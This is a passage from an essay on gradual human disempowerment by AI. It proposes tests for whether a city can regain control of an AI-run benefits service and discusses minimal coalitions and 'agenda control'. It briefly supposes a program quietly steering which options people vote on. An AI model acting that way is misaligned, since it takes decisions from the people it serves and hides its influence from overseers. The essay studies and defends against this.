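The same response argues that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could increase people's control. A resident who could never have read a 300-page budget could ask an AI what it means for her street and how to object. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares this to elections, in which citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives without losing control, as long as they can still understand, criticise and replace them. So how much people delegate matters less than whether they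 can take the work back or give it to someone else.

The critic also expects a slow process to give people time to respond, with AI's help. This argument is persuasive if people keep measuring what they are losing. The imaginary city had less than three years before it could no longer run its benefits service by hand, and its usual statistics would not have shown this coming.

Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave feedback could explain the rise. Anthropic reports that users tended to rate such conversations poorly once they appeared to have acted on them, so people notice some of these problems, but only afterwards. This is direct evidence about individuals, but it doesn't measure whether an institution can still work without AI.

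### Testing whether people can regain control

Figures on AI use are a poor measure of disempowerment. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who write all their code with AI haven't necessarily lost any power. The city would learn more from tests like these:

| Test | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | Recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged | Rechecks find many errors, but few appeals succeed |
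| Time to restore manual service | Run one district without the software for two weeks a year | Restoring the service takes longer than claimants can wait |
| Power to change the system's aims | Time a real change from the council's vote to its effect | Only the supplier can make the change |
| Attention of human approvers | Add cases with known errors to their work | They approve most of the errors |

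A low success rate for appeals could mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers always defer to it, and the random rechecks help to tell these apart. A commenter on the proposal notes that staff may spot an error and still do nothing, for example because they fear liability, so when the city tests approvers, it should check that somebody corrects each planted case.

The power to change aims is closest to control at the scale of humanity, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes as a collective ability to set and reset goals. Suppose a newly elected council wants the system to give more weight to people missing out on benefits than to overpayments. Elections still control the system if the council's staff can specify, test and install that change within a few months, but the vote has changed very little if the supplier refuses and nobody else can do it.

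In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring who can settle a decision by looking at minimal coalitions, which are groups that can decide something together but could not if any member left. A hiring panel of five that needs three votes to decide has ten such groups. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people, and three consist of one person and both AI systems. People still hold most of the seats, but they can decide without an AI system's vote only if all three agree.

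This count would miss a problem that Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, in which AI chooses the options people vote on. All five panel members could be human while a program picked the shortlist. The city could test for this by secretly adding a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to each shortlist. If the panel often hired them, the program would have been excluding people the panel wanted.
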